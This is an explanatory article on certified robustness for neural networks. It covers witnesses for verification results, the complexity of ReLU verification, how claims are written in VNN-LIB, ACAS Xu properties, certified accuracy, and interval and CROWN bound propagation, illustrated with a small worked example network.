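# Certified robustness and sound bounds as witnesses for neural network decisions

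## What counts as a witness for a network's decision

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a neural network gives the same decision for every input in a stated region. The region is usually a neighbourhood of one example, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a fixed amount at each pixel. The certificate is calculated from the network's weights, so unlike ordinary testing, it also covers inputs that nobody has tried. This work is part of neural network verification. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) traces the field to networks used as controllers in autonomous systems, with work on robustness coming later.

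A classifier takes a list of numbers, such as pixel values, and passes it through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. Verification research mostly deals with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t). A ReLU neuron is active when its argument is positive and passes through unchanged, and inactive when it outputs zero. The last layer has no ReLU and produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The network's decision is the class with the highest logit.

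Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two classes, A and B:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- logit of A = h₁ + 2.2
- logit of B = h₂

On the input (1, 0), both neurons output 1, so the logits are 3.2 and 1, and the decision is A. One run of the network from input to logits is called a forward pass.

Small changes to an input can reverse a network's decision. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that changes to an image too slight for a person to notice could change how even very accurate networks classified it. Researchers call inputs altered this way adversarial examples, and a program that searches for them an attack. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a car's vision unit that fails to recognise pedestrians, and they consider the problem unresolved. Adversarial training, a common partial remedy, adds the worst altered inputs found so far to the training data,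 but it offers no guarantee about alterations that the search missed.

### Answers that come with evidence

The notion of a witness comes from the theory of algorithms. A conventional program takes an input x and returns an output y, which its user has to trust. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argue for programs that also return a witness w. A separate program, the checker, accepts the triple (x, y, w) only if w proves that y is the correct output for x. Their first example is testing whether the points of a graph can be coloured with two colours so that every edge joins points of different colours. If they can, the colouring is the witness. If they cannot, the witness is a closed loop with an odd number of edges, because alternating two colours around such a loop leaves two neighbouring points with the same colour. The user only needs to check that the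 graph contains this loop, and does not need to know why every graph that cannot be coloured this way contains one.

A witness for a claim about a neural network is an object that lets someone check the claim without trusting whoever made it. McConnell and colleagues require that a witness be easy to check, and that it be easy to prove that a valid witness implies a correct answer. The second condition excludes a complete record of the program's run. Anyone can replay the record, but they would have to prove the program correct before concluding from it that the answer is right. For the same reason, a neural network verifier's log file is not a witness.

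Conventional software verification already has an annual competition that evaluates both verifiers and validators, which are tools that check witnesses (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 edition had 16 validators for C programs and three for Java, and its validation track covered 229,118 witnesses that verifiers had generated for C programs. Where the competition supports a witness format, a verdict of "correct program" earns points only if at least one validator confirms the accompanying witness. A verifier gets 15 minutes of processor time per task, while a validator gets five minutes to check a correctness witness and 90 seconds to check a violation witness.

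### One input against infinitely many

The difference between those last two limits fits a general asymmetry, which the small network also shows. The claim that it decides for A on every input whose coordinates are each within 1.5 of those of (1, 0) is false, and the point (1.5, −1.5) is a complete witness of that. The point lies in the region, and its coordinates have sum 0 and difference 3, so the logits are 2.2 for A and 3 for B. Such a point is called a counterexample, and a single forward pass on it is enough to refute the claim.

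An attack could easily miss the counterexample. Suppose someone tries the centre of the region and three of its four corners: (2.5, 1.5), (−0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −1.5). All four points yield A even though the claim is false.

With a radius of 1 instead of 1.5, the centre and all four corners yield A, and this time the claim is true. Proving it requires an argument that covers every point in the region, because the five tests leave infinitely many points unchecked. Everywhere in the region, x₂ is at least −1. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals (x₁ + x₂) − 2x₂, so it is at most (x₁ + x₂) + 2, and therefore at most h₁ + 2. Since h₂ is the larger of that difference and zero, h₂ is also at most h₁ + 2. The logit of A is h₁ + 2.2, so A leads by at least 0.2 at every point in the region, which a reader can confirm by checking the algebra.

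Finding such an argument took an observation about how the two neurons move together. People can't readily find one this way for a network with thousands of neurons, so software has to do it. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) point out that users of the tools of the time could confirm a reported counterexample by evaluating the network, but a report that no counterexample existed typically came with no witness. They set out to close this gap with proof trees and a simple checker.

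### Why short proofs are not expected in general

Complexity theory gives a reason to think the asymmetry is deep. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short witness that a program can check quickly. Here "short" and "quickly" mean that the witness's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem belongs to the class coNP if every "no" answer has such a witness. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP translates into it efficiently.

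The relevant problem is to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. For a robustness claim, the input constraints describe the region, and the output constraint requires a rival class's logit to be at least as high as that of the expected class. If such an input exists, the claim fails. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, although both halves of their proof needed repair.

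The first half shows that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues take the violating input as the witness and check it with a forward pass. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, noticed that the input consists of real numbers and that nothing in the argument limits how many digits they need. They instead use a list of which neurons are active and which are inactive as the witness. Once that list is fixed, each ReLU either passes its argument through or outputs zero, so the whole network is linear. The search for a violating input becomes a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. By a standard theorem, if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length, so a short violating input exists after all.

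The second half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. The translation gives each variable one network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of c is 1 − c. A clause whose three terms have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

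y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

Each clause's value is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. The ReLU keeps this value at exactly 1 when several terms are true. A final neuron adds the values of the n clauses, and the output constraint requires the sum to be n, so any assignment that meets the constraint satisfies the formula.

Network inputs are real numbers, so they can take values other than 0 and 1. If a and b are both one half, the clause "a or b or c" would count as satisfied although neither variable has a truth value. To rule out such values, Katz and colleagues add the expression ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ) for each input x and a tiny constant δ, and require its value to lie between 0 and δ. This fails because the expression is 0 at x = ½, which is within the permitted range. Sälzer and Lange found and corrected this error, and the theorem still holds. One condition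 that works is ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) = ½. The left side is the distance from x to ½, so between 0 and 1 only the two endpoints satisfy it.

The problem is also hard for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange show that one hidden layer and a single output suffice for hardness. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show that the problem is still NP-complete for deep networks that are only four neurons wide and take a single number between 0 and 1 as input. They encode a truth assignment in that number as a string of base-4 digits, with 1 for true and 3 for false. The problem is solvable in polynomial time at width one, and widths two and three remain open.

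A robustness claim asserts that the answer to the violation problem is "no". If every true robustness claim had a short, quickly checkable proof, NP would equal coNP. Isac and colleagues draw this conclusion for proof-producing verifiers. Whether the two classes are equal is an open question, but most complexity theorists expect that they are not.

Long proofs can still be easy to check step by step. McConnell and colleagues note that a proof that no assignment satisfies a logical formula may be exponentially long and yet easy to check. The difficulty is the number of steps.

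### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers ReLU networks and linear claims in general, and concerns how the difficulty of verification grows with their size. If P (the class of problems computers can solve in polynomial time) differs from NP, no verifier can settle every query in polynomial time. If NP differs from coNP, no proof format provides short proofs for every true claim. Neither result applies to a single network. The five-line argument above is a short proof for one network, and a much larger network may have a short proof too, particularly where the expected class leads by a wide margin.

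Verification is known to be easy for some families of networks. Without any ReLUs, it reduces to linear programming, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) records. With a bounded number of ReLU neurons, it can be done in polynomial time, as Sälzer and Lange show, because one can check every pattern of active and inactive neurons. The same reasoning helps when a region is so small that most neurons cannot change state inside it. Having few inputs helps less, because brute-force enumeration is essentially optimal in its dependence on the number of inputs, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). To get around this limit, the same paper suggests special architectures or training methods that guarantee efficient verification.

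The worst case is also a poor guide to practice. Treating each ReLU as two cases gives up to 2ⁿ sub-problems for n neurons. Katz and colleagues worked on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each had 300 ReLU neurons, and so up to about 10⁹⁰ sub-problems. They still proved several properties of these networks, because their algorithm could ignore many of the neurons. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) attributes the gain to delaying case splits as long as possible, but notes that the worst case is still exponential.

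### Sound, complete, and three verdicts

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a claim and returns "proved", "refuted" or "unknown". It is sound if every claim it marks "proved" is true, and complete if, given enough time, it marks every true claim "proved". Either property alone is trivial to obtain, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "proved" is complete. The theorem above allows a fast verifier that is sound but incomplete, and a complete one that sometimes takes far too long. In practice, a complete verifier also returns "unknown" when it runs out of time.

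The scoring rules of the annual competition for neural network verifiers show where witnesses exist today. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool gets ten points for a correct "holds" or "violated", zero for "unknown", a crash or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong result. When tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must prove it. The organisers run its counterexample through a fixed reference program and penalise a rival only if the input breaks the claim without any numerical tolerance. A "holds" verdict needs no comparable evidence and stands unless somebody produces a valid counterexample. The software competition applies a stricter rule to its correctness verdicts.

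People readily misread the two remaining outcomes, an attack that finds nothing and a verifier that returns "unknown". Suppose a very simple verifier bounds each logit of the small network separately. The logit of A is never below 2.2, because h₁ is never negative. Within radius 1, x₁ − x₂ is at most 3, so the logit of B is at most 3. Since 3 exceeds 2.2, these bounds do not rule out B having the higher logit, and the verifier returns "unknown". It also returns "unknown" within radius 1.5, where the upper bound on B's logit rises to 4.

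| | Claim true (radius 1) | Claim false (radius 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack finds nothing | There is no counterexample to find | The attack tried the centre and three corners and missed (1.5, −1.5) |
| Verifier returns "unknown" | The bounds 2.2 and 3 are too loose to show A's lead of 0.2 | The bounds 2.2 and 4 leave room for B but identify no input where B wins |

A failed attack and an "unknown" result can each occur whether the claim is true or false, so neither establishes which it is. A failed attack may reasonably raise someone's confidence, especially if the attack has a good record on similar networks, but it gives a third party nothing to check. An "unknown" shouldn't count against the network, since loose bounds or a short time limit can produce it, as can a real fault.

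## Stating the claim: region, property and margin

A claim about a network consists of an input region R and a property P of the network's output. It is true if P holds for every x in R. For a classifier that puts some example in class c, P is usually that c keeps the highest logit throughout the region. The margin over a rival class j is the logit of c minus the logit of j, so the claim becomes an inequality:

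(logit of c at x) − (logit of j at x) > 0, for every x in R and every class j other than c.

With ten classes there are nine margins, and the claim is true exactly when the smallest value any of them takes in R is positive. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, call this value the worst-case logit difference. A verifier computes a lower bound on it and reports the decision as proved if the bound is above zero. Claims about other quantities take the same form. According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN accepts any claim that F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, as long as the verifier supports the functions that make up F.

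Take the small network again, with the constant in A's logit changed from 2.2 to −0.75. A's margin over B is now

m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.75.

At x = (1, 1) the neurons output 2 and 0, so m = 1.25 and the decision is A. Let R be the box of radius 0.5 around this point, where both coordinates lie between 0.5 and 1.5. Wherever x₁ + x₂ is not negative, the formula simplifies to

m(x) = min(x₁ + x₂, 2x₂) − 0.75.

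Neither term inside the minimum can fall when a coordinate rises, so the lowest margin in the box is at the corner (0.5, 0.5), where m = 0.25. The claim is therefore true. For a box of radius r up to 1, the lowest margin is at (1 − r, 1 − r) and equals 1.25 − 2r. At radius 0.7 it is −0.15, so the corner (0.3, 0.3) is a counterexample. The lowest margin reaches zero at r = 0.625, which is the exact safe radius. A wins everywhere in any smaller box, and at 0.625 the two classes tie along the lower edge.

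### Regions around an example

The region in this example is an ℓ∞ box, the most common kind in the field, with radius ε = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers often set ε to 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pixel value can then change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps, independently of the others.

An ℓ2 ball limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. One pixel may account for the full ε, or many pixels may each change a little. For the same ε, an ℓ∞ box extends much farther from its centre than an ℓ2 ball does. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the corners of the box are √3072 ≈ 55 times as far from the centre as its faces are. With ε = 0.031, the corners lie at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, far outside the ball of radius 0.031.

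Neither shape describes camera motion, which changes most pixels together in a pattern set by the scene. The MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues still include in the 2026 competition, defines its regions by camera motion. Its networks sort indoor objects into 20 classes, and the camera either shifts along one axis or turns about another. As the camera moves, the image traces a curve through a space of 5,376 pixel values. The benchmark replaces this curve with a box that lets each pixel take any value between its lowest and highest on the curve. A proof for the box also covers the camera motion, but a counterexample from the box may be an image that no camera position produces.

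Another approach puts the source of the variation inside the network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that joins an image generator to a classifier of handwritten digits. The region is a ball in the generator's input space, and the points in it correspond to different amounts of shear, a slanting distortion. The certificate covers the images that the generator can make, so its value depends on how realistic they are. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives a formula that gives pixel values directly from the camera's position and angle, so it needs no generator. Text needs a different kind of region, because a sentence has no numerical neighbourhood until software turns it into vectors.

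### Operating ranges: ACAS Xu

A region need not surround an example. ACAS Xu, the prototype collision-avoidance system that Katz and colleagues verified, advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when an intruder comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. The 45 networks that replace the table take up less than 3 MB in total, with one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

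Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left and right turns (1.5° per second), and strong left and right turns (3° per second). The network's decision is the output with the lowest score, so the margin has the opposite sign from a classifier's.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties over ranges of these measurements. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching:

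- its distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- its direction is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead
- its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, which is nearly opposite
- the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they tested it on. The property does not specify which of the four turns a network should advise. Other properties are more specific. Property 5, for example, requires "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Property 8 was false, and its counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations.

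The ten properties are still a standard test. The 2025 competition checked the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, making 186 instances, each with a 116-second time limit.

### Writing the claim down for a machine

Competition tools read a claim from two files. One holds the network in ONNX, a general exchange format for trained models, and the other holds the region and the property in VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the syntax of the following lines, which state the claim about the small network on the box of radius 0.5. X[0] and X[1] are the inputs, and Y[0] and Y[1] are the logits of A and B. A complete file also begins with a line giving the format's version.

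```
(declare-network small
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.5))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.5))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.5))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.5))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

The last line states the opposite of the desired property because a VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample. The answer "unsatisfiable" therefore means that the robustness claim is true. With ten classes, the last assertion would join nine comparisons with "or", since one rival class is enough to change the decision.

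Version 1.0 of the format had no formally defined syntax, and different tools accepted incompatible variants of it. It also could not state which kind of numbers a claim was about. Matthew Daggitt, one of the developers, announced version 2.0 on the vnn-list mailing list in December 2025. In the new version, the word "real" in a query lets a verifier treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, although the network rounds when it runs.

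The language covers only addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparison, so people sometimes move part of the property into the network. Kaulen and colleagues describe a power-grid benchmark whose constraints involve sines and cosines. Its proposers added layers that compute how much each constraint is violated, so the query only has to limit those violations.

The meaning of the claim also depends on what the ONNX file includes. If a program rescales pixels from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] before they reach the network, a radius of 8/255 on the original image becomes 16/255 at the network's input. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) warn in *TorchLean* that a certificate for the wrong exported graph is still a certificate, but for a different computation from the intended one.

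### Margin, distance to the boundary and class separation

A large margin at the example itself is not a witness for robustness. Multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by ten makes every logit ten times as large and raises the small network's margin at (1, 1) from 1.25 to 12.5. But the margin is still zero at exactly the same inputs, so no decision boundary has moved and the safe radius is still 0.625. The usual formula for turning logits into probabilities would give A a probability of 78% before the change and more than 99.999% after it.

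The distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest input change that reduces the margin to zero. It is measured in the units of the input, so rescaling the logits does not change it, and it equals the safe radius for the chosen norm. It can vary a good deal between inputs to the same network. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary inputs to an ACAS Xu network at ℓ∞ radii from 0.01 to 0.1. Three passed at every radius, while the other two had safe radii between 0.025 and 0.05. They concluded that acceptable thresholds must be set separately for different inputs.

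Margins and distances to the boundary can rank inputs differently. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a model margin-consistent if the two rankings agree. The small network is margin-consistent in the ℓ∞ norm, where the distance is half the margin wherever A wins, but not in the ℓ2 norm. The point (0, 1.9) has a smaller margin than (1, 1), 1.15 compared with 1.25, but its ℓ2 distance from the boundary is larger, 0.81 compared with 0.625. Where the rankings agree, margins can help find fragile decisions with little computation, but a ranking alone does not give a radius.

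Class separation is a property of the data alone. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class in four datasets. The smallest distances they found were well above the radii that researchers usually test:

| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
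|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN training figure excludes three of 73,257 images, two of them duplicates with conflicting labels and one very noisy. Restricted ImageNet also had a few such cases.

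Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct everywhere within r of the data. Their proof uses a rule that assigns each input to the nearest class. An example moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the rule still classifies it correctly. They conclude that accuracy and robustness are compatible in principle on such data. The theorem does not show that any particular trained network is robust in this way, so it cannot replace a certificate.

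### How a true claim can mislead

A verifier checks only the claim it is given, and a poorly chosen claim can be true but not very useful. For example, the radius may be too small to matter. Some MetaRoom instances cover a camera shift of 10 micrometres, less than the width of a human hair, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A moving robot will jolt its camera by far more than that.

If the radius is large, the right answer may change inside the region. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered MNIST digits within fixed ℓ∞ radii until people read them as different digits. They counted an alteration as successful when more than 70% of the people asked agreed on a new label. At radius 0.4, their automated method succeeded on 37% of the images and manual editing on 88%. They then tested the altered images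 on a network that had certificates at this radius for 87% of test images. Its answers matched the human labels on 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of the manually altered ones. The certificates were correct, but the answer they guaranteed was wrong for every image that had become a different digit.

These results also show that class separation in a dataset is not enough to justify a radius. Half of the MNIST training distance in the table is about 0.37, but at a radius of 0.3 Tramèr and colleagues changed the human label on 21% of images with automated alterations and on 26% with alterations made by hand. The distance in the table does not account for these altered digits because it was measured only between images in the dataset.

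A region can also leave out the disturbances that people expect. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* found systematic weaknesses to changes of perspective in networks from the verification competition, and practical vulnerabilities to camera motion in a runway classifier. An ℓ∞ certificate with a small radius does not cover a tilt that moves an edge by several pixels. A verifier cannot determine whether a region matches real use, because that depends on the application.

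A decision can be robust without being correct. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every input and is therefore perfectly robust but useless.

The property can also be wrong. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant and much slower intruder, but found counterexamples in 35 networks. The behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues call a counterexample a "false positive" if a domain expert would not regard it as a violation.

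### Certified accuracy

Researchers usually score a whole network by its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves the decision at a stated radius. Because this measure uses the true labels, a classifier that always answers "dog" scores only on images of dogs. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of test inputs for which the network is both correct and robust at that radius, since a verifier can fail to prove true claims, and the share that survives an attack is an upper bound, since an attack can miss counterexamples.

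Suppose the small network's test set consists of four inputs that all belong to class A:

| Input | Margin | Exact safe radius (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 5.25 | 2.625 |
| (1, 1) | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | −0.15 | none, the decision is wrong |

Ordinary accuracy is 75%. With a complete verifier and enough time, certified accuracy is also 75% at radius 0.1, but it falls to 50% at 0.5 and 25% at 1. The figure for 0.5 alone doesn't distinguish (3, 3) from (1, 1), although one has four times the safe radius of the other. It also doesn't distinguish between the two failures, one of which is a misclassification and the other a correct decision that is safe at a smaller radius.

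The average can also be high when one class does badly. On a test set with ten classes of equal size, certified accuracy can be 87% overall but zero for one class and nearly 97% for each of the others. This figure doesn't guarantee robustness on new inputs, because an input that arrives after deployment has a certificate only if someone runs the verifier on it.

Results on competition benchmarks are not certified accuracies, because the benchmarks' designers select the instances. Kaulen and colleagues report that the proposers of a benchmark of small vision transformers removed CIFAR-10 images on which an attack succeeded or a simple verifier found a proof. The share of solved instances then measures how well tools perform on the harder images that neither method settled.

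### Choosing the shape of the region

Certified accuracy applies one region to every input. The reverse approach is to fix the input and look for the largest region on which the decision holds. A single radius can understate that region considerably. The radius around (1, 1) is 0.625 because the boundary runs below the point, at x₂ = 0.375. There is no limit in the other direction, and A wins at every point whose coordinates are both above 0.375. A box with separate lower and upper limits for each coordinate can cover more of this area.

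It then matters how one measures the size of a box. Most methods maximise volume, according to *Are Safety Guarantees in Neural Networks Safe?* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026). But volume can favour very thin boxes. A rectangle with sides of 10 and 0.01 has an area of 0.1, more than the 0.09 of a square with sides of 0.3. If the input lies at the rectangle's centre, one coordinate can change by only 0.005.

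Papamichail and colleagues optimise a different measure, the apothem, which in a regular polygon is the distance from the centre to a side. Their algorithm finds an optimal box by this measure, and the number of verifier calls it needs grows in proportion to the diameter of the input domain. Each call can still be slow because it has to settle a robustness claim. For volume, they prove that no algorithm that relies on verifier calls can find the optimum, even if the calls take no time. They also compute "dual certifications", boxes that contain every instance of a class, which set an upper limit on a certificate's size. In a preliminary comparison on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the shortest edge of their boxes was at least twice as long as in earlier work.

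## Computing a sound lower bound on the margin

Computing the exact minimum margin over a region is NP-hard, so most verifiers start with a sound lower bound, a number that the true minimum cannot fall below. They usually find it by bound propagation, which computes limits for each layer in turn and finally for the margin.

The example is still the network with the margin

m(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.75

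on the box of radius 0.5 around (1, 1). The true minimum there is 0.25, so a sufficiently tight bound will prove the claim. As before, h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two neurons.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation keeps two numbers for every neuron, a lowest and a highest possible value. Suppose a neuron's argument is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The argument is smallest when every xᵢ with a positive weight is at lᵢ and every xᵢ with a negative weight is at uᵢ. For a whole layer with weight matrix W, let W⁺ be W with the negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ be W with the positive entries set to zero. The new limits are

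- lower limit = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
- upper limit = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

ReLU then turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

The proof that these limits are sound is short. Assume that every value entering a layer lies in its interval. If wᵢ is positive or zero, wᵢxᵢ is at least wᵢlᵢ, and if wᵢ is negative, wᵢxᵢ is at least wᵢuᵢ. Adding up these inequalities gives the lower limit, and reversing them gives the upper one. ReLU never falls when its argument rises, so it sends values between l and u to values between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). The values leaving the layer therefore lie in their intervals as well. The network's inputs lie in theirs by the definition of the region, and the rest follows layer by layer. (The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding needs separate treatment.)

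On the example, the calculation goes as follows:

- x₁ and x₂ lie in [0.5, 1.5]
- x₁ + x₂ lies in [1, 3], and x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1]
- h₁ lies in [1, 3], and h₂ lies in [0, 1]
- the margin is at least 1 − 1 − 0.75 = −0.75.

This is one unit below the true value, although the interval for each neuron is exact. The output h₁ equals 1 only at the corner (0.5, 0.5), and h₂ equals 1 only at (1.5, 0.5), so no input produces both values. The last step combines them anyway because an interval doesn't indicate which inputs produce which value. The calculation therefore treats each neuron as if it had its own copy of x₁ and x₂.

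Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, illustrate the same loss with the same two sums. If x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], the sum of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ is 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. Intervals give [−4, 4], twice the true width. The excess multiplies from layer to layer, so it can grow exponentially with depth. In their experiments, they saved memory by splitting a tighter method across two GPUs and falling back on intervals for some of the inner layers. On handwritten-digit networks with 256 neurons per layer, this shifted the lower bounds by up to 5.64 at four layers and up to 792 at six. All the bounds were still sound, but a bound that is hundreds of units too low will rarely prove anything.

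Interval bounds are fast to compute, taking roughly as much computation as two forward passes. They are loose for networks in general, but Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that a network can be trained so that its interval bounds are tight.

### Straight lines around a ReLU

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss by bounding each neuron with linear functions instead of fixed numbers. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used version called CROWN. Another verifier, DeepPoly, uses the same linear bounds for ReLUs.

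Suppose a neuron's argument a lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always active and its output is a. If u is at most 0, its output is always 0. Only an unstable neuron, with l below 0 and u above 0, needs an approximation. The graph of its output is flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises in a straight line to (u, u). The smallest convex shape containing this graph is the triangle with those three points as corners.

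The top side of the triangle gives the upper line:

ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

No other upper line is tighter anywhere in the range. Any line that stays above ReLU must be at least 0 at l and at least u at u, so it cannot pass below the segment joining (l, 0) and (u, u).

Several lines can serve as the lower bound on the ReLU, because the triangle has two lower sides, 0 and a, and a single line can follow only one of them. Any line αa with a slope α between 0 and 1 is valid, since it is at most a for positive a and at most 0 for negative a. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid also fit between two lines, which CROWN builds from tangents and chords joining the ends of the range. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, bounding these functions took only about 20%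 more time than bounding ReLU.

### Substituting back to the input

The margin is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs. To bound it from below, the verifier works backwards:

1. It replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its upper line.
2. It writes the arguments in those lines as weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, and collects the coefficients.
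3. It repeats both steps until only the network's inputs remain.

Each replacement can lower the expression but never raise it, so the result is a linear function A·x + d that lies at or below the margin throughout the region. This improves on interval bounds because each input's coefficients are added up first. If one neuron raises the margin as x₁ grows and another lowers it, the two effects partly cancel before the verifier computes the worst case.

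The worst input is then easy to find. In a box of radius ε around x₀, changing coordinate i lowers A·x by at most ε|Aᵢ|, so the minimum is

A·x₀ + d − ε‖A‖₁,

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of A's entries. In an ℓ2 ball, the worst change points directly against A, and the last term becomes ε times the Euclidean length of A. The general rule for an ℓp region is to measure A in the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, which mathematicians call the dual norm.

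In the example, h₁ is always active, so it equals x₁ + x₂. The neuron h₂ is unstable, with l = −1 and u = 1, and its upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. It has the coefficient −1 in the margin, so the upper line is the one to use:

m(x) ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − 0.75 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1.25.

At (1, 1) the right-hand side equals 0.75. The coefficients add up to 2, so the bound is 0.75 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.25. That recovers half of what the intervals lost, but it still doesn't prove the claim. The same calculation for a box of any radius ε up to 1 gives:

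| Method | Lower bound on the margin | At ε = 0.5 | Largest radius it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.25 − 4ε | −0.75 | 0.3125 |
| Linear bounds | 1.25 − 3ε | −0.25 | 0.417 |
| True minimum | 1.25 − 2ε | 0.25 | 0.625 |

Linear bounds certify a radius that is a third larger than the one intervals certify and two thirds of the exact radius. For ℓ2 balls around the same point, they come proportionally closer to the exact radius, certifying about 0.55 out of a possible 0.625.

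For a deeper network, the verifier needs limits l and u for every neuron before it can draw any lines. CROWN obtains them by treating each neuron's argument as if it were the network's output and substituting back from there. It does this for every layer, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the depth. Zhang and colleagues still handled networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. Because the lines change with ε, the certified radius usually has no simple formula like the one here, so Zhang and colleagues found it by binary search.

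On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the certified ℓ∞ radius averaged 0.00997 over 100 images. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it averaged 0.00169. These radii were 21% and 26% larger than those from Fast-Lin, an earlier method that always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. They are still small compared with the radii of 0.1 and 0.031 that researchers usually test on these datasets.

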